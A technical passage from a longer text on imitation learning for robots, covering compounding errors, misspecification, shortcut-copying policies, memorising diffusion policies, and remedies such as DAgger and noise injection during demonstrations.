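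Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using trained policies as demonstrators. The shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, didn't grow with the horizon in either task, and it fell slightly in the Atari game.

### When the policy class leaves out the demonstrator

All of these log-loss results assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. In practice it often doesn't, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*. For example, an operator may know that a cup is full and tilt it less, while the camera image looks the same for a full cup and an empty one. No setting of the network's weights can then reproduce the operator's behaviour, even with more recordings.

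Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that when no available policy matches the demonstrator exactly (misspecification), error can again grow with the horizon $H$. They measure error as the squared Hellinger distance between the policy's runs and the demonstrator's, which is zero if the two have the same distribution. In their example, the best available policy is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, but training with log loss selects one at a distance of order $H\varepsilon^2$, capped at a constant.

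Changing the loss has limited benefit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up separate losses for each step can let errors grow by a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. A statistical method avoids this growth but takes too much computation to be practical. The researchers also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth for one simple class of models. The results also apply to language models, where each token is a step.

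Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for the effect in three simulated walking and running tasks. They trained demonstrators that received the simulation's full state, then trained policies to imitate those demonstrators from only the last three observations, which didn't always reveal that state. As they lengthened the runs from 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly, even as a share of the maximum reward, while DAgger's grew less.

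Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the policy could represent the demonstrator. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. The comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it is between two separate sets of experiments, both with trained networks as demonstrators. The explanation is plausible for robots, since operators often see and feel things that the cameras do not capture.

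### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A language model can choose exactly the same token as the demonstrator, but a robot's network that outputs joint angles will almost never match the operator's exactly. The probability $q$ of at least one disagreement is then essentially 1, so the bound $Rq$ is uninformative. The robot's performance depends instead on how large the errors are and whether they shrink or grow.

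Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small imitation errors can grow exponentially, even if the system is *exponentially stable* both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. In an exponentially stable system, a disturbance fades, so that after $t$ steps its effect is at most $C\gamma^t$ times its original size, for some constant $C$ and some $\gamma$ below 1.

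Their main result concerns *simple* policies. These react smoothly to the current state, and any randomness in their actions has the same distribution in every state. A network trained with squared error is a typical example. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which some learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to a small value $e_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. For any learner that returns a simple policy, though, there is a task in the family on which its rollout error is at least a constant times

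$$\min\left\{1.05^H e_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here $L$ limits how steeply the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that slope can change. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling, which is lower for policies that can change more abruptly. The result holds for behaviour cloning and for any other method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

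The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. In a simplified version, $x_t$ is the arm's sideways deviation from the demonstrated path and $u_t$ is the correction:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{t+1} = -1.05\,x_t + u_t$$

In the first system, an uncorrected deviation stays on the same side of the path and grows by 5% a step. In the second, it also grows by 5% a step but switches sides each step. The demonstrator knows which system is real and stays exactly on the path, so the recordings from the two systems are identical, with $x = 0$ and $u = 0$ throughout.

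Now the learned policy makes a tiny error and leaves the path. Near the path, a smooth policy behaves roughly like $u = kx$ for some number $k$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $k + 1.05$ in one system and $k - 1.05$ in the other. Choosing $k = -1.05$ removes the deviation in one step in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. For any $k$, the deviation grows by at least 5% per step in at least one of the systems.

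These simplified systems are unstable without control, which makes the result look less surprising than it is. The actual construction adds a second dimension, and both of its systems are stable without control. The demonstrations near the resting point lie entirely along that second dimension, where the two systems and their demonstrators behave identically. Copying the demonstrator there cancels the interaction that made the first system stable. In the standard version of the construction, the sideways correction $k$ must then lie between −2.25 and −0.25 to stabilise the first system and between −0.06 and 1.94 to stabilise the second, so no value stabilises both. A policy that did nothing would be stable in either system, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator.

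Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on 8,192 demonstrations of the first system. As training with squared error went on, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell but the error in rollouts rose. Random inputs ended up working better than any of the learned policies, because the system's stability kept the errors from random inputs from building up.

The theorem describes a worst case, and imitation can work much better on ordinary tasks. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but its shortfall didn't grow with the horizon. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for simple policies, which doesn't mean that a particular robot arm will fail.

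### Policies that escape the bound

The lower bound assumes a simple policy, meaning one that is smooth, uses only the current state, and has the same randomness everywhere. The simplified example shows that if a policy lacks any one of these properties, the bound from this particular construction no longer applies.

A policy that keeps track of time can alternate between the two corrections, $u = -1.05x$ and $u = 1.05x$. If the first is wrong, the deviation grows to 2.1 times its size, and then the second removes it. A policy with memory can do better by using the system's response to the first correction to identify which system it is in. Action chunking also avoids this failure, because the policy executes several actions without reacting to each new state.

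A policy can also choose between the two corrections at random at every step. Each step then has a 50% chance of removing the deviation and otherwise multiplies it by 2.1. After ten steps, only about one run in 1,000 still has a deviation, but in that run it is nearly 1,700 times its original size. The random part of the action depends on $x$, so this policy isn't simple, even though its average action is always zero. A deterministic policy without memory can get a similar result by switching abruptly between the corrections as the distance from the path changes, but this makes it far from smooth.

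In the experiments, a diffusion policy did better than a network trained with squared error, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. The demonstrator had only one way of doing the task, so the advantage can't come from capturing several ways of doing it. This fits Kang's results for ACT.

Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for complex policies preliminary, since it shows that such policies can avoid this error growth in one difficult construction but not that they are safe in general. For a broader class of smooth random policies, errors still either grow exponentially or shrink more slowly than the prediction error as data is added. No policy class helps if the system is unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on a fingertip. In some such tasks with enough dimensions, any learner's error can double at every step until it reaches a constant,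 even if the policy has memory.

### Demonstrations that spread around the path

The two systems look identical only because the demonstrator never leaves the path. A few recordings that start slightly to one side of the path would show how the arm responds and which correction the demonstrator uses.

The held-out loss doesn't reveal this gap. Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, using a linear model. In this model, the loss weights a policy's squared error in each direction by how much the demonstrations vary in that direction. Suppose the variance is 1 along the path and 0.0001 across it. A correction that is wrong by 1 across the path adds only 0.0001 to the loss, while one that is wrong by 0.1 along the path adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. In a rollout, the error across the path may be the one that drives the arm away. Zhang and colleagues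 construct two policies where the one with the lower held-out loss has the higher error in rollouts.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently *spread*. The demonstrator's states at each step after the first must have a probability density over a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. The logarithm of that density can't change too steeply inside the region, and the states must rarely lie near its edge or beyond it. The demonstrator must also make the system stable, though it needn't be stable when left alone. If the policy and the demonstrator are both smooth and deterministic and the prediction error is small enough, then

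$$\text{rollout error} \;\le\; c\,H\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\text{prediction error} + \sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is an upper bound on how often the demonstrator is near or beyond the edge of the region. The constants $C$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly disturbances fade under the demonstrator's control, and $c$ depends on the number of dimensions and on the size and smoothness of the actions. The bound grows in proportion to $H$, whereas the earlier result allowed growth like $1.05^H$ or even $2^H$.

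The argument has three steps. First, because the density of recorded states changes gradually, states close to a demonstrated one are nearly as common in the recordings, so a policy with a low average error on the recordings also has a low average error on nearby states. Second, a smooth policy can't have a large error confined to a narrow gap between these states. Third, if the policy stays close enough to the demonstrator's actions everywhere within a small distance of the path, stability keeps the arm within that distance. The next action is then also accurate, and this repeats until the end of the run.

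This result is the strongest theoretical reason for collecting varied demonstrations. With the right data, an ordinary policy trained with squared error can avoid compounding errors without action chunking, diffusion or querying the expert during training. *Spread* here means only variation in positions and speeds around the path, in every direction the policy might drift, together with the demonstrator's correct response. Changing the tablecloth doesn't add spread. The theorem also doesn't cover shortcuts such as relying on the operator's shadow, because it assumes that the policy receives the true state.

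Skilled operators also tend to reduce the spread of states in the recordings. Suppose the arm starts anywhere within 10 centimetres of the path and the operator corrects a tenth of the remaining deviation at each step. After 50 steps, the recordings cover only states within about half a millimetre of the path. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the states may only need to be spread out when pooled over the whole run, if the demonstrator follows the same rule throughout. They also expect the argument to extend to methods that inject noise while recording. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the lower bounds to motivate changes to the data and the action chunks.

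None of this shows that a diversity objective would help, because the theorem is about the states in the recordings, not variety in the policy's behaviour. A diversity objective may send the arm to new places, but it doesn't supply the demonstrator's action there. It can also increase the prediction error, which the bound requires to be small.

Demonstrations can have several modes without being spread out. If fifty demonstrations pass the bowl on the left and fifty pass it on the right, with each group following nearly the same path, they form two narrow bundles with a gap between them. The policy has two routes to copy but no example of how to return to either one. Demonstrations of a single route can meet the theorem's condition if the operator starts from many positions around it and the recordings show how to get back.

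## Copied shortcuts and memorised trajectories

Demonstrations from many starting positions can teach a policy how to return to the path, but only if the policy bases its actions on where the arm and the cup are. It may instead repeat its last command, or replay whichever demonstration looks most like the current scene. In both cases, held-out loss can be a poor guide to task success. The loss can be very low for a policy that repeats its last command, even if it fails every rollout. A policy that replays demonstrations can still do the task despite a high loss.

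### Causal confusion, inertia and copycats

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the first problem with a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. But braking causes the light, so when the network drives, the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well. Relying on a shortcut like the brake light is called *causal confusion*, and a typical sign of it is that extra information makes the policy worse.

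De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong, by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out loss and the game score. In an earlier driving study that they cite, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

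*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes the *inertia problem*, in which the misleading input is the car's own speed. In recordings, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so the policy learns that stopped cars don't move.

In the *copycat problem*, the misleading input is a history of observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once on the recorded data, at the switch from brake to throttle, but it would never set off if it were driving. The policy doesn't need to receive the previous action directly, because two successive camera images can reveal it.

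Wen and colleagues checked for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated tasks, the network predicted the imitating policy's actions more accurately than the demonstrator's. On a simulated humanoid, its error was 38 times lower for the policy. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run. Cowling's diffusion policy, which often stayed in its starting position because the operator had paused there, may have had a related fault.

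### Why held-out recordings hide the copying

Suppose the cup policy receives its previous command along with the camera image. In a ten-second demonstration, the gripper starts open, closes on the cup and opens again over the saucer. The gripper command changes only twice in 500 decisions, so a policy that always repeats the previous command is right 99.6% of the time.

The same applies to the joints. A joint that turns at 20 degrees a second moves only 0.4 degrees between commands, so a policy that repeats the last angle is off by 0.4 degrees. A policy that predicts the angle from the image might be off by 1 degree, because the operator never takes exactly the same route twice. Its squared error would then be 1, compared with 0.16 for the copying policy. The copying policy therefore has the lower loss on both training and held-out data, even though it never moves.

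The previous command is a useful input in the recordings because the operator chose it while looking at the cup. In a rollout the policy chooses it, so it no longer reflects what the operator saw. Holding out more demonstrations doesn't reveal this problem, because the operator chose the previous command in those too.

### The swap test

A swap test shows which inputs a policy relies on, without running the robot:

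1. Take a frame from a held-out demonstration and note the policy's action.
2. Copy one input, such as the last command, from another moment into this frame. Leave the other inputs alone.
3. Run the policy on the mixed frame. Measure how far its action has changed, and how close it now is to the demonstrator's action at the other moment.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of frames and for each input.

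If the action follows the last command and barely responds to a different image, the policy is copying.

*AERO-VPA* (Lee, 2026) used this test on a policy for flying a simulated drone through forests. The demonstrator was a planning program that knew where every tree was. The policy received images with depth, the next waypoint, the drone's measured velocity and the last velocity command. After training on about 5.5 million frames, the policy gave velocity commands on held-out frames that were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the planner's, and it chose the same type of manoeuvre in 98.0% of frames. Yet it failed all 60 test missions, crashing in about half and timing out in the rest.

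The table gives the median change in commanded velocity, in metres per second, when Lee swapped each input on the planner's held-out frames. For comparison, the planner's own commands in two different frames differed by a median of 1.13 metres per second.

| Policy | Last command | Measured velocity | Image | Waypoint | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 of 60 |
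| Behaviour cloning, last command removed | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 of 60 |
| One round of corrections | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 38 of 180 |
| Two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 23 of 180 |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity removed | – | – | 0.43 | 0.42 | 24 of 180 |

The first policy mostly copied its last command and almost ignored the image. When Lee removed that command from the input, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. Swapping the velocity had affected the first policy only moderately because the last command still supplied nearly the same information. Testers should therefore swap related inputs together as well as one at a time.

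The rounds of corrections used DAgger with the planner as the expert, and the planner also took over when the drone was in danger. The first round produced the first successes, but the second did worse, and none of four versions of a third round beat the first. These versions removed inputs, hid them at random during training, or gave more weight to frames where the command changed. The version in the last row did respond to the image and the waypoint, but its commands were much less accurate, so removing the copied inputs wasn't enough to make it fly well. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

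The corrections changed the policy's behaviour in ways the table doesn't show. The first corrected policy sometimes responded strongly to the image in states it reached during its own flights. A swap test should therefore include frames from rollouts as well as from demonstrations.

The planner's access to the map may also have limited the gains. In the states that the first corrected policy reached, 34% of the planner's commands pointed outside the camera's view or where the depth reading was invalid, compared with 3.7% on the planner's own flights. A policy that receives only the current image can't reliably learn such corrections, which is another instance of the misspecification problem. A separate safety filter, which kept obstacles in memory for 15 seconds, raised this policy's successes from 38 to 94 without retraining.

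A swap test shows whether an input affects the action, but not whether the effect is correct. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PERTURBOT*, add this check by making two kinds of edit. One kind, such as rewording the instruction, should leave the action unchanged. The other, such as naming a different object, should change it by a known amount. Let $R$ be the unwanted change after the first kind of edit, relative to the size of the correct action, and let $S$ be the fraction of the required change that the policy makes after the second. With both limited to values between 0 and 1, the score is

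$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores its inputs has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 saved models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success in trials designed to expose shortcuts, but only 0.31 with ordinary task success. However, the second kind of edit needs extra expert recordings to establish the correct change.

### When the copied input is part of the answer

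In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the copied input is built into the training target. They keep a large pretrained policy fixed and train a small network to correct it. When an operator takes over, the small network learns the difference $a_h - a_b$ between the operator's action $a_h$ and the base policy's proposed action $a_b$. At run time the robot adds the small network's output $\Delta$ to the base policy's action and carries out $a_b + \Delta$.

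Suppose the base policy proposes an angle of 30 degrees and the operator chooses 32, so the target correction is 2 degrees. If the small network receives the 30 as an input, it can predict the operator's 32 from the camera images and subtract 30. The robot then carries out $30 + (32 - 30) = 32$. The base policy's proposal cancels out, so the small network has to learn the whole action from a few corrections.

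Guo and colleagues prove that giving the network $a_b$ makes its task equivalent to behaviour cloning. If $f = a_b + \Delta$ is the combined policy, then

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = f - a_h$$

The left side is the error in the correction, and the right side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator directly. When $\Delta$ can be any function of the inputs, including $a_b$, every choice of $\Delta$ corresponds to exactly one $f$. The two problems therefore have the same solutions, however many corrections the operator provides. More data could improve the resulting policy, but it wouldn't turn the problem back into one of learning small corrections.

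The proof doesn't show that training will cancel the base policy, since $f$ can also be the base action plus a small change. The evidence that it does is experimental. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the base policy succeeded in 57.5% of rollouts. Adding a correction network that received the base action gave 40%, and withholding the base action gave 95%, although the network still received the size of the base policy's proposed step. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered back and forth over the target until time ran out. The percentages suggest 40 rollouts per setting. If so, the drop from 57.5% to 40% could be chance, but the gap between 40% and 95% is too large for that.

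### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that diffusion policies trained on small datasets mostly memorise. At run time, such a policy finds the training image most similar to the current one and reproduces the actions paired with it. This would explain why diffusion policies with high held-out loss often produce good rollouts.

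To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, with one demonstration at each of 30 positions and an empty square in the middle. They then compared its movements with the demonstrations, using the score

$$1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

where $\tau$ is the policy's movement, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest demonstrations, and $d$ is the average distance between matching points. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. When the cup stood between demonstrated positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the four neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. It also did this when He and colleagues moved the cup through the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view.

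The most extreme test replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a movement very like one of the demonstrations. With unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat the same one or two movements. A high score means that the policy repeated a demonstration, whether or not that demonstration was suitable.

He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. An image encoder turns the two camera images and the gripper's pose into a list of numbers, and the table stores this list for every training frame. At run time, the robot finds the closest stored frame and carries out the actions recorded after it. If the closest frame is too different, the system reports an unfamiliar scene. On familiar cup positions, one version of the table succeeded in every rollout, as did the diffusion policy. That version took about 9 milliseconds to choose its actions,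 compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used less than 1% as much memory as the policy.

One argument is that memorising helps when data are scarce. A diffusion policy may have more than 100 million parameters but be trained on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. These are too few to learn how the movement should change between them, so repeating a movement that worked is safer than generating a new one. The policy also chooses again from new images after each action chunk, so it can switch to a demonstration that fits better. Small mismatches often don't matter. For example, if the gripper opens to 8 centimetres and the cup is 6 centimetres wide, a replayed movement can be off-centre by up to 1 centimetre in either direction and still grasp the cup.

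The evidence comes from a small dataset, and He and colleagues say they don't know whether the lookup table would work as well with a larger one. A later version of their study reports that a policy with substantial pretraining did interpolate between actions. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of more data, using an artificial task with four equally good ways to act in each situation. With 1,000 observations and one action recorded for each, a diffusion policy memorised that action and missed the other three. With 100,000 observations, it produced all four and no longer repeated its training examples. Memorisation in diffusion policies therefore depends on the amount of data.

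Chew Chia and colleagues also kept the total at 1,000 examples but recorded 100 actions for each of ten observations. The policy trained on these examples produced all four modes about equally often but still memorised its training actions, so varied behaviour is not evidence that a policy has stopped memorising.

### Familiar trajectories in vision-language-action models

Replay is less useful when the object is far from its demonstrated position. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Affordance Field Intervention* that VLAs often move the arm to where an object used to be, a failure they call a "memory trap". On a real arm, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 17 of 20 rollouts with the object in a familiar position. With the object moved 10 centimetres, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 3 of 20 in one direction and 4 of 20 in the other. At 15 centimetres, the successes fell to 1 and 0. This fits the zero scores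 on LIBERO-PRO after similar changes.

Going to the old position doesn't prove that the arm is repeating one particular demonstration, because a policy that had learned a typical route and ignored the object's position would do the same. But the movements still seem usable. Xu and colleagues added a system that detects when the arm has stopped far from its target, moves it back, and guides it using a 3D map of the scene. With the object moved 10 centimetres in both directions at once, successes rose from 6 to 13 out of 20 without retraining.

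These results limit He and colleagues' argument more than they contradict it. Replaying a demonstration works if the object is still within the gripper's margin for error, and a 10-centimetre shift puts it well outside. Pretraining on large datasets doesn't guarantee that a VLA will adapt its movements to the object's new position.

### Which failures varied data can fix

Varied data can keep a robot from relying on a shortcut if some demonstrations separate the misleading cue from the real reason for the action. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot can learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. As with the operator's shadow, more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help, but moving the bowl relative to the cup would make the shortcut fail during training. Varying the lighting could do the same for the shadow.

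Liu and colleagues tested this difference on a real robot, using $\pi_{0.5}$ to put named objects into containers. Doubling the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 raised success from 42% to 48% but barely changed two faults. An object near the wrist camera diverted the arm in 66% of trials, down from 68%, and the arm lifted after closing on nothing in 80%, down from 82%.

They then went back to 500 demonstrations, edited distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, wrote more detailed instructions, and added relabelled clips of random and failed movements. With these changes, success rose to 84%, and the two faults fell to 20% and 24%. The changes had fairly specific effects. For example, the distracting objects alone reduced the first fault to 36% but left the second at 80%.

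The second fault is harder to fix because successful demonstrations never show what to do after an empty grasp. The added clips showed an empty gripper doing things other than lifting, but none showed a recovery, and new labels can't add one. An operator would have to demonstrate opening the gripper and trying again.

Varying the scene doesn't fix a policy that copies its last command, because the demonstrator's commands change smoothly in every scene. Lee's drone policy still copied after training on flights through 200 different forests. Corrections on the policy's own states are more relevant because they include cases where the last command was wrong, but they didn't remove the copying in that study. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting state to identify misleading inputs, then hides them from the policy. On two simple simulated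 tasks, this worked nearly as well as removing the inputs by hand.

Driving on more roads wouldn't fix the brake-light shortcut, because the light comes on with the brake everywhere. Engineers would have to hide the light or switch it independently of the brake. For their correction network, Guo and colleagues' solution was to withhold the base policy's action.

More varied positions help a policy that replays demonstrations, but covering every position can take many demonstrations. Suppose the cup can stand anywhere in a square 40 centimetres wide, and a replay works only within 1 centimetre of a demonstrated position. Covering the area with a square grid takes 841 demonstrations. If the handle can also point in 12 directions that each need a different grasp, the number rises to about 10,000. A policy that can interpolate between positions and angles could need far fewer.

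## Remedies that correct, perturb or smooth the policy

Some remedies for overfitting involve asking an expert for more answers or deliberately disturbing the demonstrations. Others restrict how the policy responds to small changes. A diversity objective is worth adding only if it works better than these remedies with similar amounts of expert time, simulator access or computation.

### DAgger, step by step

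DAgger, the interactive method mentioned earlier, is short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the existing data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2.

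If the cup policy tilts the cup by ten degrees, the operator gives turning the wrist back as the correct action. The next policy then trains on tilted cups, which the original demonstrations lacked.

At two seconds per decision, the operator would need about 28 hours per round to label the 50,000 decisions in a hundred rollouts of the cup task. A planning program can label them faster, but in Lee's drone study the planner's labels often depended on obstacles that the policy couldn't see.

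Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger relies on testing each policy on the states it generates, then using those states to help train the next policy. Under suitable conditions on the learning algorithm, the policies' average error over many rounds comes close to the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. At least one policy must therefore have a similarly low error on the states it generates. The guarantee is weak if no available policy can reproduce the expert's actions.

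### Recoverability

A low error rate on the policy's own states keeps the damage small only if mistakes are easy to repair. This property of a task is its *recoverability*, measured in the earlier bound $uH\varepsilon$ by $u$, the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator then takes over. A slightly crooked grip on the cup might lose five steps. If the cup falls and breaks, the run loses all its remaining steps, so $u$ can be as large as the horizon $H$.

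The bound comes from handing over control one decision later at a time. Let $J_t$ be the average loss when the policy makes the first $t$ decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest. Then $J_0$ is the demonstrator's loss and $J_H$ is the policy's. Moving the handover from $t-1$ to $t$ changes only who makes decision $t$. If the policy gets that decision wrong with probability $\varepsilon_t$, the change costs at most $u\varepsilon_t$ on average, so

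$$J_H - J_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}(J_t - J_{t-1}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} u\,\varepsilon_t = uH\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error rate on states the policy reaches. With 500 decisions and one error per 1,000, the loss is at most 5 steps if $u = 10$. If $u = 500$, the bound is 250 steps. DAgger therefore turns quadratic growth into linear growth when $u$ stays fixed as the task gets longer. When $u$ grows with $H$, the bound is quadratic again.

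A robot with continuous actions makes some small error at almost every step, so counting wrong actions doesn't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, uses *incremental stability* as the counterpart of recoverability. Take two runs of the same system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $a_t$ and $a'_t$. The system is incrementally stable if, for some constant $C$ and some $\gamma$ below 1,

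$$\lVert x_t - x'_t\rVert \;\le\; C\gamma^{t-1}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\gamma^{t-1-k}\lVert a_k - a'_k\rVert$$

With $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 millimetres in every command shifts the arm by at most 1 millimetre, however long the run lasts. The definition also applies when the demonstrator controls the arm, in which case $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are disturbances added to the demonstrator's commands.

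### Letting a person take over

Some versions of DAgger switch control between the policy and the expert during a run. Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that this switching can make the robot oscillate, which makes it hard for a person to steer. In a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble and hands control back once it is safe. This gives cleaner corrections and requires less labelling, but the person may steer the robot far from the states the policy would have reached.

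Wang and Kantor tested HG-DAgger on a simulated planar arm with three links that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They used a path planner in place of a person. Behaviour cloning on 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of runs. One round of interventions raised this to 79.9%, and five rounds raised it to 87.3%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the policy's own mistakes, because they didn't test the same amount of extra data from ordinary demonstrations.

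HG-DAgger gave no clear improvement over behaviour cloning on a harder task, in which an arm used camera images to reach an engine lever through a narrow, cluttered space. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 58.0% of runs, and HG-DAgger in 57.4% after one round and 58.1% after two. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time for a person to intervene.

### Noise during the demonstrations

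Instead of waiting for the policy to make mistakes, an engineer can disturb the robot while the expert is demonstrating. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. Laskey and colleagues' DART (2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands and matches its shape to the policy's errors. Let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $(a_\pi - a_E)(a_\pi - a_E)^\top$, where $a_\pi$ is the policy's action and $a_E$ is the expert's. Wang and Kantor give the covariance of the noise as

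$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{H}\cdot\frac{\hat\Sigma}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$, adds up the squared errors in all action dimensions. If the policy's average squared error is 0.04 sideways and 0.01 vertically, then 80% of the noise variance goes into sideways movement. The number $\alpha$ sets the total amount. It should match the error of the finished policy, which nobody knows in advance, so engineers have to tune it. They may need new recordings each time, with the expert steering an arm that shakes.

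Wang and Kantor avoid this by adding the noise after recording. They estimate its size from a diffusion policy's predictions, shift the recorded states and compute commands that lead back to the recorded path. On the flat arm, this raised HG-DAgger's success rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points. It matched the best of several fixed noise levels without having to try them all. On the engine-lever task, success was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but with standard errors of more than four points. The method requires a way to connect nearby states, which is easy when the commands are joint positions but much harder when a cup is slipping through a gripper.

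Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that noise doesn't need to match the policy's errors. The expert records some demonstrations normally and others with noise of a fixed size $\sigma$ in every action direction. The data must contain the expert's intended command, not the noisy one the robot carried out. Nobody has to run the learned policy or hold another recording session.

The two systems used earlier to explain exponential growth show why this works. Their clean demonstrations look identical, but one disturbed step is enough to tell the systems apart. If noise pushes the arm 0.1 to one side, the expert responds with a command of −0.105 in the system where deviations stay on one side and +0.105 in the one where they switch sides.

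The theorem assumes that the system is incrementally stable under the expert's control, though not necessarily on its own. It also assumes that the physics, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and $\sigma$ is below a limit set by the smoothness, then

$$\text{rollout error} \;\le\; c\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{prediction error}$$

Both errors are sums of squares over a run, and the prediction error covers the clean and noisy demonstrations together. The constant $c$ depends on the system but not on $H$, so the growth is linear in $H$.

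This requirement is weaker than Simchowitz and colleagues' condition that demonstrations spread out in every direction. The noise and the policy's errors both enter through the robot's commands, so the noise pushes the arm furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest. The demonstrations need little coverage of directions that commands hardly affect.

It helps to include clean demonstrations and to train on the intended commands rather than the noisy ones. Noise shifts the average path slightly, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues construct a case in which training only on noisy runs almost always leaves an extra error of order $\sigma^4$. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training on the noisy commands severely reduced performance at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved it. With enough noise, a single recording session did about as well there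 as DAgger and DART. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise, because early policies produced poor rollouts or DART shaped the noise too aggressively.

These experiments used trained policies as experts, which tolerate added noise. Noise that is harmless to a simulated runner could make a person spill a full cup, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit very dexterous tasks. Contact between a gripper and a cup also isn't smooth in the sense the theorem requires.

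### Experts under different physics

A robot may also face different physics from the demonstrations, such as a heavier cup. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, showed that a version of GAIL trained under one level of gravity did much worse when gravity changed. The same happened with the robot's mass. Their remedy uses a few training environments, for example with 50%, 100% and 150% of normal gravity, and a separate expert for each. The policy practises in all $N$ environments and minimises

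$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j(s)\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_E^j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

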